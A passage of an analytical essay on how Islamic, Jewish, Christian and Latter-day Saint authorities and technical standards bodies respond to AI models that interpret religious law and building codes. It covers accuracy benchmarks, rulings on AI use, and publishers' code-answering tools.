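Fifty-one of the questions contained a false assumption. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa required for a salam contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer than 10% of the false assumptions, while the worst model accepted 86%. People who consult a mufti often already have the law slightly wrong, so accepting a false assumption matters more in practice than missing an exam question.

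Elmahjub and colleagues also found that models did worse at listing exact conditions than at some tasks that experts consider harder, such as matching a case to a legal maxim. They conclude that models can discuss principles fluently while lacking precise knowledge of the texts. That seems plausible, but some of the evidence is limited. Scores on one of the advanced tasks vary only in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that the task had just five questions.

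Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89% of the Islamic law questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To see which school each model tends to follow when the user doesn't specify one, they also asked 800 questions that named no school and offered the correct rulings of four different schools as the options. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash chose each school's ruling about equally often.

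The statistics behind this finding are hard to reconcile. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference, with a chi-squared value of 16, after they corrected for the number of models. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, its preference for the Hanbali school would give a value of at least 48. Either that test used far fewer answers or one of the figures is wrong.

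An even split between the schools, which they treat as the absence of bias, may be worse for the person asking than a consistent preference. Suppose she asks about three details of a ritual on which all four schools differ, and the model picks a school at random each time. The chance that all three answers come from the same school is 4 × (1/4)³, or one in sixteen, so she will most likely get a mixture that no school teaches. ‘Ayyad warns that AI can combine opinions in this way into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse. A model that always gave the Hanbali view, and labelled it as Hanbali, would serve her better than a balanced one that didn't mention schools.

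Multiple-choice tests also show less than written answers do. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, a July 2026 study, compared AI systems across six areas of Islamic knowledge and found them weakest at legal reasoning and at representing the different schools, and strongest at interpreting the Quran and giving ethical guidance. The strong result on Quran interpretation fits a little awkwardly with Dar al-Ifta's separate ruling on that subject.

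*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) provides the only comparison of language models with scholars. It contains 3,465 questions on seven fields of classical Islamic learning, including law. Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of them without looking anything up and scored 75% overall, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on the same questions. On open-ended questions with no passage to read, Gemini scored 77% and the professors 75%, and every other system did worse than the professors. Fanar-Sadiq, a working Qatari system that searches Islamic sources before it answers, scored 67%, about the same as GPT-5.1.

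The test may have favoured Gemini, because the researchers used an earlier Gemini model to draft questions and Gemini models were among the graders of the open answers. The professors were also working outside their specialities. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that leading models know much less about the classical texts than a typical professor does, and the models released since then are probably better. Dar Al-Ifta's case against AI fatwas would already be somewhat weak if it rested only on accuracy.

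To make the questions gradable, Gaben and colleagues usually named the author, book or school, or accepted any answer from a fixed list. This allows for differing views within Islamic law, but it doesn't test the choice of which view to apply to the person asking. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic finance and Islamic law, is closer to a mufti's work. Its ten-point scale for fatwa answers gives four points for the central ruling and two for conditions and exceptions, and graders flag any answer that omits a condition that would change the ruling.

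They also flag answers that avoid giving a clear ruling. A model that replied to the Ramadan traveller by asking how many days she had fasted might therefore lose marks, even though a good mufti would ask that first. A better test would leave out a fact that changes the ruling and give credit only to models that ask for it.

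## Jewish, Christian and other religious authorities

Jewish law distinguishes answering an exam question from advising a person. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* reproduces a rule that a scholar gives a ruling only when he decides a case that has actually come before him. A student may say which authority he thinks the law follows, because nobody's case depends on his answer.

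Chatbots often apply religious texts to a user's circumstances. For example, a user describes her kitchen, and the chatbot quotes a genuine passage and tells her how it applies. Whether the chatbot has interpreted the passage, and whether that matters, depends a good deal on who holds interpretive authority in her tradition.

### Rabbis and responsa

A posek is a rabbi who decides questions of Jewish law, or halakhah, and a responsum is a posek's reasoned written answer. The posek usually works through the Talmud, later codes such as the sixteenth-century Shulchan Aruch, and earlier responsa before reaching a conclusion about the case. No single office can bind all Jews, so a responsum guides the person who asked and gains wider authority only if other rabbis and communities accept it.

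David Bashevkin, who hosts the Jewish podcast 18Forty, argues that a rabbi's authority comes from a community, not a diploma, so a machine can't have it. His argument doesn't address the possibility that a community could give a chatbot much the same authority by continuing to follow its answers.

In June 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, which stands between Orthodox and Reform, approved a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins by 18 votes to none. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) sets out principles that should govern what such machines do. Its central conclusion, according to Nevins, is that a human must remain responsible. Rabbis can apply this principle to chatbots that answer halakhic questions, but the committee didn't write it for them, since the vote came three years before ChatGPT. Even an approved responsum leaves the final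 decision to each congregation's rabbi.

Reform responsa are advisory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, the responsa committee of the Reform rabbis' association answered a rabbi who had used AI to create works such as poems. The committee concluded that he may acknowledge his own part but has "no right to hide the contribution of the AI program". It suggested the credit "Written by AI with input from Rabbi Ploni" (Rabbi So-and-so).

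Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis have issued the outright bans. In June 2023, 25 of them signed a proclamation against AI chatbots on the grounds that the output is full of heresy, according to the Jewish journal Sapir. The Skver Hasidic community also banned AI as a "window into heresy", according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026), which reported that American Hasidim were still debating the subject this August. These bans bind only people who accept the authority of the rabbis who issued them. Better accuracy wouldn't lift the bans, because they concern what believers might read. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) compares the Haredi view of AI as a threat to the whole social fabric with the secular left's view.

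### What a rabbi is supposed to add

Other Orthodox rabbis use models heavily but still refuse to let them rule on Jewish law. In *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, Amar (2026) describes a lesson by Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads an Israeli yeshiva and tries something with AI nearly every day "because it gets half the things right". Models have referred him to responsa that don't exist, and he says the answers to almost all his complex questions contain something invented.

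Harel divides a posek's work into four tasks. A model may help to find information, provided the rabbi checks the books. It may also suggest a starting point for applying the law to a complex case or developing a new ruling. But Harel would not let it decide between authorities who disagree.

Harel would object to a perfectly accurate model too, because he thinks a posek needs reverence for Heaven and humility. When people bring him a question, he is afraid of saying something incorrect. He sees that fear as part of ruling and not just a means to accuracy, so he wouldn't be satisfied if a sceptic replied that fear is useful because it makes rabbis careful, and that researchers can measure whether a model is careful. His lesson is one rabbi's opinion. He also discussed two articles in the Torah journal *Techumin* that disagree about whether AI could ever be a posek, though both reject relying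 on it now.

Gil Student, a rabbi at the Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, argued on a November 2025 panel published by 18Forty that an original ruling is an act of Torah study and worship. In his view, neither a machine nor a non-Jewish scholar who had mastered every text could perform that act, even if the answer was technically correct. Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) quotes him on Isaac of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French rabbi who held that anyone capable of ruling is commanded to do so when nobody more capable is available.

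Rabbi Aryeh Klapper, who runs an Orthodox study centre in Boston, was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that somebody who asks a human posek and gets a bare answer hasn't studied Torah either. His own worry is who is responsible for a wrong answer. He asked who would then bring the sin offering, the biblical sacrifice for an unintentional sin. A model can't bring one, so the user stays responsible, and the danger is that users will think they have handed that responsibility over.

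Klapper nonetheless expects that on the vast majority of questions, people will fairly soon do better by asking an AI than by asking their local rabbi. His objection therefore doesn't depend on models making mistakes.

*AI Paskening Halacha*, an Orthodox column whose title means "AI ruling on Jewish law", says that students learn much of how to rule through apprenticeship, and that each community has its own tradition of which opinions to combine and which not to. A model trained on books would presumably miss whatever rabbis never wrote down.

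### An exam for rabbis

In autumn 2026 the engineers Ben Naivud and Sam Weiss tested leading models for their project HalachaBench, using 60 questions from five of the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination exam papers. The questions were published after the models were trained, and the models had no access to books or the internet. Each model answered each question three times. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 79.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 73.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 72.8, according to the Israeli news site Kipa (2026).

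The marking is the weak point. The exams have no official answer key, so Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the marking guides and GPT-6 Astra graded the answers. No rabbi checked the guides or the answers, and the same two models took the top two places. The project checked about 2,000 sources in the guides against Sefaria's online library, which should catch invented sources. But if Fable 5.1 didn't know of an important opinion, it would leave that opinion out of both the guide and its own answer, and lose no marks.

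HalachaBench's engineers say in NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026) that an older OpenAI model beat a newer one because it gave fuller answers, so the scores partly reflect length. Models did best on prayer and tithes, where Jewish law is more formal, and worst on marital intimacy and family purity.

The exam result on intimacy matters because the 18Forty panel discussed embarrassment as a reason people might turn to AI. Student noted that not everyone is comfortable asking a rabbi, and hopes that AI will reach people who now ask nobody. Intimacy is an obvious subject for such questions, and if the exam results carry over to ordinary use, it is also the subject on which AI's answers will be least reliable.

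Rabbi Avraham Stav called the results fascinating but wanted to know how the models would do with access to books and the internet. He remarked that, unlike human rabbis, the models don't need to answer him on Shabbat, when observant Jews don't use computers.

### The Catholic teaching office

Catholics have a much clearer hierarchy of authority. The magisterium, or teaching office, belongs to the pope and the bishops in communion with him. In *Dei Verbum* (1965), the Second Vatican Council taught that only this living office can authentically interpret the word of God. "Authentically" here means with authority, so even a good reading by a biblical scholar isn't binding.

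The Catholic Church's main text on AI before this year was *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Pope Francis approved the note, which is meant for parents, educators and others who pass on the faith, according to Vatican News' *Artificial Intelligence and Humanity* (2025). The two departments treat AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it and warn against "creating a substitute for God", as America Magazine reported.

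The note carries the authority of the offices that issued it, but it is teaching, not a code of conduct. A priest who wants to know whether he may use a model to outline a sermon will find principles in it rather than a specific rule. Filipović, a German ethicist, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. *AI and the Vatican* contrasts it with the doctrine department's usual notes, which have often corrected errors or reviewed practices contrary to the faith.

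Pope Leo XIV has since issued a higher-ranking document, an encyclical, which is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and that date places it in the Church's social teaching.

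His informal remarks bear more directly on interpretation. In an interview for a biography published in September 2025, he said he had refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would answer people's questions in a virtual audience. In February 2026 he told priests in Rome to resist the temptation to use AI to prepare homilies, the sermons given at Mass. Priests have good reason to take these remarks seriously, but they are not church law.

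Canon law, the Church's legal code, reserves the homily to a priest or deacon. The rule governs who preaches, so a priest who reads out a model's text has arguably followed it even if he wrote none of the homily. Cameli (2026), in *Priests*, asks priests not to do this and asks the same of parents, teachers and catechists, but he speaks only for himself.

### Churches where no single office binds

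Protestant churches generally hold that scripture outranks any church body. The Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of belief that many Presbyterian churches still use, says church councils "may err, and many have erred", and should be used as a help, not as the rule of faith. Presbyterian assemblies can still discipline a minister. Baptist congregations govern themselves, so the resolution on AI passed in 2023 by the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, expressed the view of that meeting but did not bind any congregation.

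A chatbot can't usurp the office of final interpreter in a church that has no such office, and a believer who tests its reading against the Bible is doing roughly what the Reformers wanted. But such a church also has nobody to announce that a popular chatbot gives bad readings of Paul. Any influence the chatbot gains comes through individual readers.

### The Latter-day Saint handbook

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has nearly 18 million members and believes that God still gives revelation, through a living prophet for the whole church and to individuals for their own lives and duties. Its leaders gave employees a set of AI principles in March 2024 and added a section on AI to the General Handbook in December 2025. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* sets out four principles for members' church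 assignments:

- members who use AI should do so in uplifting ways that uphold the church's standards and teachings
- AI can't replace the individual work and spiritual guidance that talks, lessons, prayers and blessings require, but it can help with research, editing and translation
- leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters
- members should not put sensitive information into AI tools that the church doesn't provide or manage

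The *Church Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Guide* resembles a court's AI policy more than anything from the Vatican or the rabbis' committees does. It contains a non-delegation rule and a confidentiality rule. It also commits the church to telling people when they are dealing with AI, crediting AI-made content where people could be misled about who made it, and testing outputs regularly.

The handbook is official instruction, but its wording is mostly "should", and there is no penalty for breaking its four principles. The principles cover only church assignments, so a member at home can ask a chatbot what a verse means without breaking any of them. The central rule is nearly impossible to check, because a congregation can't tell whether a speaker sought inspiration and then tidied the prose with a model, or started with the model and sought inspiration afterwards.

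Gerrit W. Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told an audience in November 2025 that AI "cannot replace revelation or generate truth from God", according to the church-owned Deseret News (2025). He also wants developers to adopt an evaluation of how accurately and respectfully models portray religions, because so many people now ask AI about faith. Unlike a rule for members about whether to rely on AI, the evaluation is meant to change the models' answers.

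### When quoting becomes interpreting

Some developers try to avoid machine interpretation by limiting the model to quoting. Zach Fish, who builds AI tools for Jewish organisations, described his method to the 18Forty panel. The model searches the sources and picks the most relevant passage. Ordinary software then finds that passage in the original and copies it character for character, misprints included. The model may write linking text around the quotation but can't alter or invent it.

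In late 2025 the Orthodox Union was about to test Ohrbit, an app with a chatbot that draws on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded lectures. Student wanted the chatbot only to quote the lectures and link to them, but the feedback was that nobody wants a chatbot like that. His example was a hiker in a forest at sunset who needs to know whether she can still say the afternoon prayer.

Her question also shows the limits of quotation, because authorities disagree about whether the time for that prayer ends at sunset or somewhat later. If one lecture gives the stricter view and another the more lenient one, the software can quote both exactly, but the order in which it presents them will probably determine whether she prays. The model has then chosen between opinions, a task Harel refuses to give it, even though it has only quoted them.

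According to Klapper, most halakhic questions have several legitimate answers. If a model picks among them more or less at random, he argued, a person's religious life stops being coherent because no decision depends on earlier ones. The same can happen to a Muslim whose chatbot mixes schools of Islamic law.

Where the sources agree, Jewish law has two tests for what counts as a ruling, and they don't quite fit together. Fish cited a distinction, which he traced to the medieval German rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, between reporting what a book says and ruling in the full sense, which requires comparing cases and drawing ideas together. If a code plainly covers the hiker's case, reading it to her is only reporting. Under the rule on Sefaria's source sheet, however, an answer is a ruling if an actual case has come up, as hers has. A chatbot could answer a great many everyday questions under the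 first test, but hardly any that people ask for practical reasons under the second.

Other rabbinic tools do more than quote. Dicta, an Israeli developer of software for Hebrew texts, released an AI "rabbi" that answers in the style of a classical responsum. *Can AI ever replace a posek?* (Student, 2025) judged that the tool did not yet perform like a competent rabbi. The tool interprets by any of these tests, and the form of its answers may lead readers to assume that somebody with a posek's training vouches for them.

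Under canon 16 of Catholic law, a judge's sentence or an official's decision in a particular case counts as an interpretation of the law, though it binds only the people concerned. Applying a text is therefore interpreting it, but a chatbot's application binds no one. The chatbot Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, searches a library of church documents and cites them. It is named after the Church's teaching office, but its answers have none of that office's authority.

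A tool can quote a religious rule accurately and still give an incomplete answer. Suppose a Catholic family asks whether a fifteen-year-old cousin can be godfather at a baptism. Canon 874 sets the minimum age at sixteen, so a tool could quote that and answer no. But the same canon lets the bishop set a different age and lets the parish priest make an exception for a just cause. A better tool would mention this, though no tool could grant the exception, because only someone who holds the office can do that.

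For Protestants who hold to the Westminster view, a chatbot that applies a verse has interpreted it, and its reading has the same standing as anyone else's, so the reader must test it against scripture. The Latter-day Saint handbook addresses the speaker instead and doesn't define interpretation. It includes translation among the tasks AI can help with, although a translator of scripture often has to choose between readings.

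Authorities can also adopt a machine's interpretation after it is written. In a July 2025 article, Student argued that Jewish law can permit a religious book written by AI, even one with original ideas, if senior scholars review and approve it. Klapper proposed using a model to help create precedents for Jewish financial law, which has so few modern ones that people can't predict how a rabbinic court will read their contracts. The model would write a thousand hypothetical rulings, all of them defensible, and the Beth Din of America, a rabbinic court, would review them and endorse perhaps 750 as precedent.

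The authority in that scheme would come entirely from the judges' endorsement, so it would depend largely on how carefully they read each ruling. Reading a thousand rulings at half an hour each would take 500 hours.

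## Standards bodies and official interpretations of technical rules

Members of a standards committee must vote to approve an official interpretation of the committee's own standard, which usually takes months. Some standards publishers now also sell AI tools that answer questions about the same texts in seconds.

### Why a technical standard can bind

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code and hundreds of other standards. In a disclaimer in the 2020 electrical code, NFPA says it has no power to "police or enforce compliance". Like other standards, the code binds an electrician only if a law or contract adopts it. Similarly, companies listed on EU stock exchanges follow International Financial Reporting Standards because EU law requires it.

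In most standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a builder can ignore a "should" without breaking the rule. IEEE SA (2026), the standards arm of the engineering society IEEE, separates "normative" material, which defines what counts as conforming or is needed to implement the standard, from "informative" material, which is not officially part of it. An informative example is not binding, even though it may be the clearest explanation in the document. An AI summary that mixes normative and informative material, or turns a "should" into a "must", changes what readers think they have to build.

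### How a committee answers a question

The plumbing and mechanical officials' association IAPMO publishes the Uniform Plumbing Code. IAPMO's *Procedures for Requesting Formal Interpretation* set out these steps:

1. The requester writes to the council secretary about a single problem, identifies the passage and edition, and declares any business interest. If the question comes from a real site, the request must name everyone involved.
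2. The secretary consults staff and decides whether the committee can take the question.
3. IAPMO may reword the question, but then asks the requester and the other named parties to agree to the new wording.
4. The technical committee responsible for that part of the code votes. Members see any comments their colleagues attached to their ballots and may change their votes. Three-quarters must agree, or the question goes to the committee's next meeting.
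5. The answer takes effect 20 days after staff announce it to the parties, unless somebody appeals.

IAPMO tells requesters to allow at least 90 days.

The second step removes many questions. The committee won't decide whether a particular design, installation or product complies, though that is presumably what most people want to know. It also won't answer anything that requires reviewing plans or visiting a site, questions whose answers are already clear from the text, or questions about subjects it never considered. That leaves questions about unclear wording on subjects the committee did consider.

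NFPA has almost the same four exclusions. Earley (2020), who was secretary of the electrical code committee for 30 years, adds in *How Important Is Interpretation?* that NFPA's formal interpretations must answer a yes-or-no question about the literal text, and that the entire responsible panel votes. In one example, NFPA's *Formal Interpretation* of the 1999 fire alarm code, the requester asked whether the committee intended packet-switched networks, the kind that carry internet traffic, to fall under the section on "other transmission technologies" and not under sections on older systems. The answer was "Yes", which settled which rules applied to the new technology, but no reason was given.

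The delay is partly deliberate. An older policy, the IEEE 802.17 Working Group's *P802.17 Interpretations*, explains that a standard represents a consensus of everyone concerned, so an interpretation also needs agreement from a balance of interests, which is why IEEE can't respond instantly. An older NFPA text, reposted as *Technical interpretations*, says that a formal request may not produce an answer if the committee can't reach consensus.

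Most people therefore ask NFPA's staff instead. According to a notice reproduced on a building code forum under the title *Found in my e-mail today*, any opinion in a staff reply is the writer's personal opinion.

Earley describes a disaster at ASME, the boiler code's publisher, that made NFPA careful about this. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for such devices worked for the dominant manufacturer. He and the chair helped write a question to ASME about whether the devices could include a time delay, as Hydrolevel's did. ASME, unaware that the two had helped write the question, passed it to the chair, who answered in 1971 that the devices could not include a delay.

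The manufacturer's staff used the letter as proof that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. ASME later issued a revised reading that would have allowed the device, but Hydrolevel never recovered and sued. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME, noting that the committee members had acted with apparent authority. The original letter wasn't a formal interpretation and the subcommittee never voted on it, but it damaged Hydrolevel because it came from ASME.

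### The tools that publishers sell

The International Code Council (ICC) publishes model building codes that most American states and cities adopt in some form. ICC's *How the Code Council Is Accelerating Building Safety Innovation with Digital Solutions* (2023) announced AI Navigator, a language model tool for subscribers. A user picks a location and a code from menus, types a question, and gets an answer with references to sections of the code. By June 2026 it had answered more than 140,000 questions, according to Cilurso, an ICC product manager. That is roughly 140 a day. Readers can now also get ICC's AI summary of a section without leaving the page, so some will probably read the summary before the section itself.

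ICC describes AI Navigator as a source of answers to "basic I-Code questions" and tells users to check the sections the tool cites. On its product page, ICC gives a stronger warning: "Never take an AI's word for it." The same page advertises "Instant Compliance Answers", although IAPMO's and NFPA's committees refuse to decide compliance.

NFPA added an assistant called CASI to its subscription service, LiNK, in January 2026. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reported that CASI summarises and cites NFPA's material. NFPA markets CASI with fewer warnings. Its brochure promises "no guesswork, just instant clarity and confidence", and Facilities Dive quotes NFPA's claim that users can trust CASI because it is "grounded in official NFPA information".

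Basing a tool's answers on the official text helps, since a general chatbot may use the wrong edition or ignore a state's amendments. But people who ask for a formal interpretation usually have the right text already and disagree about what it means.

A notice that NFPA wrote long before CASI is a better guide to the status of CASI's answers than the brochure. Under it, a written or oral statement is NFPA's official position or a formal interpretation only if it has gone through the procedure in NFPA's regulations. That wording covers CASI's answers, so they rank no higher than a staff member's opinion. They may rank lower, because people can appeal a staff interpretation to NFPA's standards council, as Earley notes.

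There is very little evidence on accuracy, and nearly all of it comes from the sellers. ICC says its own experts tested AI Navigator and that it was "validated against every possible selection". "Selection" presumably means the menu choices, since nobody could check every possible question. Neither ICC nor NFPA gives an accuracy figure in this material, and no independent test of either tool seems to exist. If AI Navigator were right 95% of the time (an invented figure), about 7,000 of its 140,000 answers would have been wrong.

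A good test would be fairly easy to run, because standards bodies keep archives of formal interpretations, many of them with one-word answers. Researchers could remove these from a tool's library, ask it the same questions, and count how often it agrees with the committee. The questions would be harder than most users' questions, but a confident wrong answer to them is also most likely to mislead a careful reader.

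The *Hydrolevel* case suggests another risk. A manufacturer could reword a question until a publisher's tool gave an answer that counted against a rival's product, then show customers a screenshot. It is unclear whether a court would hold the publisher responsible. *Hydrolevel* is an imperfect precedent because the people who abused the process in that case held positions at ASME.

### Rules for the people who write standards

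Rules on AI for committee members mostly protect copyright and confidential drafts. The two big international bodies, ISO and the electrical body IEC, have become more permissive. Earlier ISO guidance banned AI-generated text and images from its content, while IEC (2025) made an exception for tools it provided. Their joint guidance, which ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reported in June, sets rules according to who licensed the tool. Experts may brainstorm with any tool, but may not use a personal account to edit or translate a draft standard. They may use a tool licensed by ISO or IEC for editing and translation, and a tool licensed by a national member may also be allowed.

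This sorting makes sense for keeping drafts secret, but it doesn't reflect the risk that a model will change a draft's meaning. A model that edits a sentence by replacing "shall" with "should" does the same harm whoever holds the licence. The guidance does tell experts to verify the tools' output.

Under the guidance, experts must not use AI as a substitute for attendance, participation or "any other decision-making activity" in developing a standard. This resembles the courts' non-delegation rules, but it is about writing standards, and the guidance's example uses don't include answering a request for an interpretation.

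Under IEEE SA's AI rule, approved in October 2025, the officer in charge of a meeting may use an approved AI application to make a transcript, but only for writing the minutes, and must then delete the transcript. Minutes can later be evidence of what a committee intended, and NFPA's fire alarm interpretation depended on intent. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) defends human note-taking at the web standards body W3C for a similar reason. Note-takers have to interpret how the room understood a discussion, and handing the job entirely to a model risks attributing views to the wrong people. The Advisory Board endorses this document, but W3C itself doesn't.

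The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, apparently has no adopted policy on AI-generated text, only drafts by individual participants. *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) would make human authors fully responsible for AI-generated content and forbid them to credit a model as an author. Whether authors should have to disclose that AI wrote a substantial part of a document is still unresolved. In June, Carpenter softened the draft's disclosure rule from "must" to "is expected to". People later ask committees to interpret changes of this kind.

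In *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), Farrell observes that people who use AI on mailing lists don't seem to ask others what they meant. He suspects that the tool picks a likely meaning and treats it as given. This would be ambiguity collapse before the standard exists. Committee members could agree on a sentence that they understand differently, and they would discover the disagreement only years later, when someone requests an interpretation.

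Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, uses AI to draft messages but decides on a position first and then checks that the draft expresses it. That seems a sensible safeguard. AI translation helps capable engineers who would otherwise struggle to take part, though Feng finds that drafts tend to hedge more than intended. The two disagree about whether it would be good for AI-assisted messages to become undetectable, but both want the IETF to develop guidelines.

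### A builder and an inspector disagree

Suppose a city has adopted ICC's residential code, which requires a guard (usually a railing) along open-sided walking surfaces more than 30 inches (76 cm) above the ground. A builder adds a flat porch roof below a tall bedroom window, and the owner plans to keep plants on it. The builder asks AI Navigator whether the roof needs a guard. In this invented case, AI Navigator answers no, on the grounds that a roof that isn't meant for regular use isn't a walking surface, and cites the correct section. The inspector thinks anybody who waters the plants will be walking on the roof, and refuses to approve the house.

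The inspector's reading governs unless a higher authority overturns it. ICC's model codes give the local building official the power to interpret them, and the city gave that power legal force by adopting the code. The builder can normally appeal to a local board and then to a court. For example, NC OSFM's *Interpretations*, a list kept by North Carolina's fire marshal, appears to show one dispute in 2015 going from a formal interpretation in April to a decision by the insurance department in May and an order from the state's Building Code Council in August.

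A formal interpretation from the publisher would help the builder more than the tool's answer, because a committee would have voted on it. It would normally be persuasive rather than binding, unless local law gave it force. Under rules like IAPMO's, the builder would have to ask a general question, such as whether "walking surface" includes a roof that people can reach only through a window, rather than whether his particular roof complies. He would then wait three months for an answer.

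The tool's answer is only as persuasive as the reasons it gives. It found the right section and offered an argument about regular use, which the builder can put to the board as his own. The fact that the tool belongs to the publisher should add very little, since no committee approved the answer and a differently worded question might have produced the opposite one. If the owner sued over the cost of the railing, the answer might help to show that the builder had acted in good faith, although ICC had told him never to rely on an AI's answer without checking it. No published ruling seems to have dealt with an answer from AI Navigator or CASI, so these conclusions are based on how the institutions work.

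The builder will probably put up the railing, because it costs less than the delay. Many inspectors' readings must become final this way, so it matters what inspectors consult. If this inspector had asked AI Navigator and accepted its answer, the house would have passed and nobody would have noticed that there was a question. If this happened across a city, authority would gradually shift from the building department to the publisher's tool. AI may also be used earlier, when plans are reviewed. *AI and Its Impact on the Building Industry* (Cilurso, 2025) lists a pilot in which a partner's AI application reviewed building plans using ICC's codes.

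The builder's best protection is to show the inspector the drawings before building the roof and get the answer in writing.
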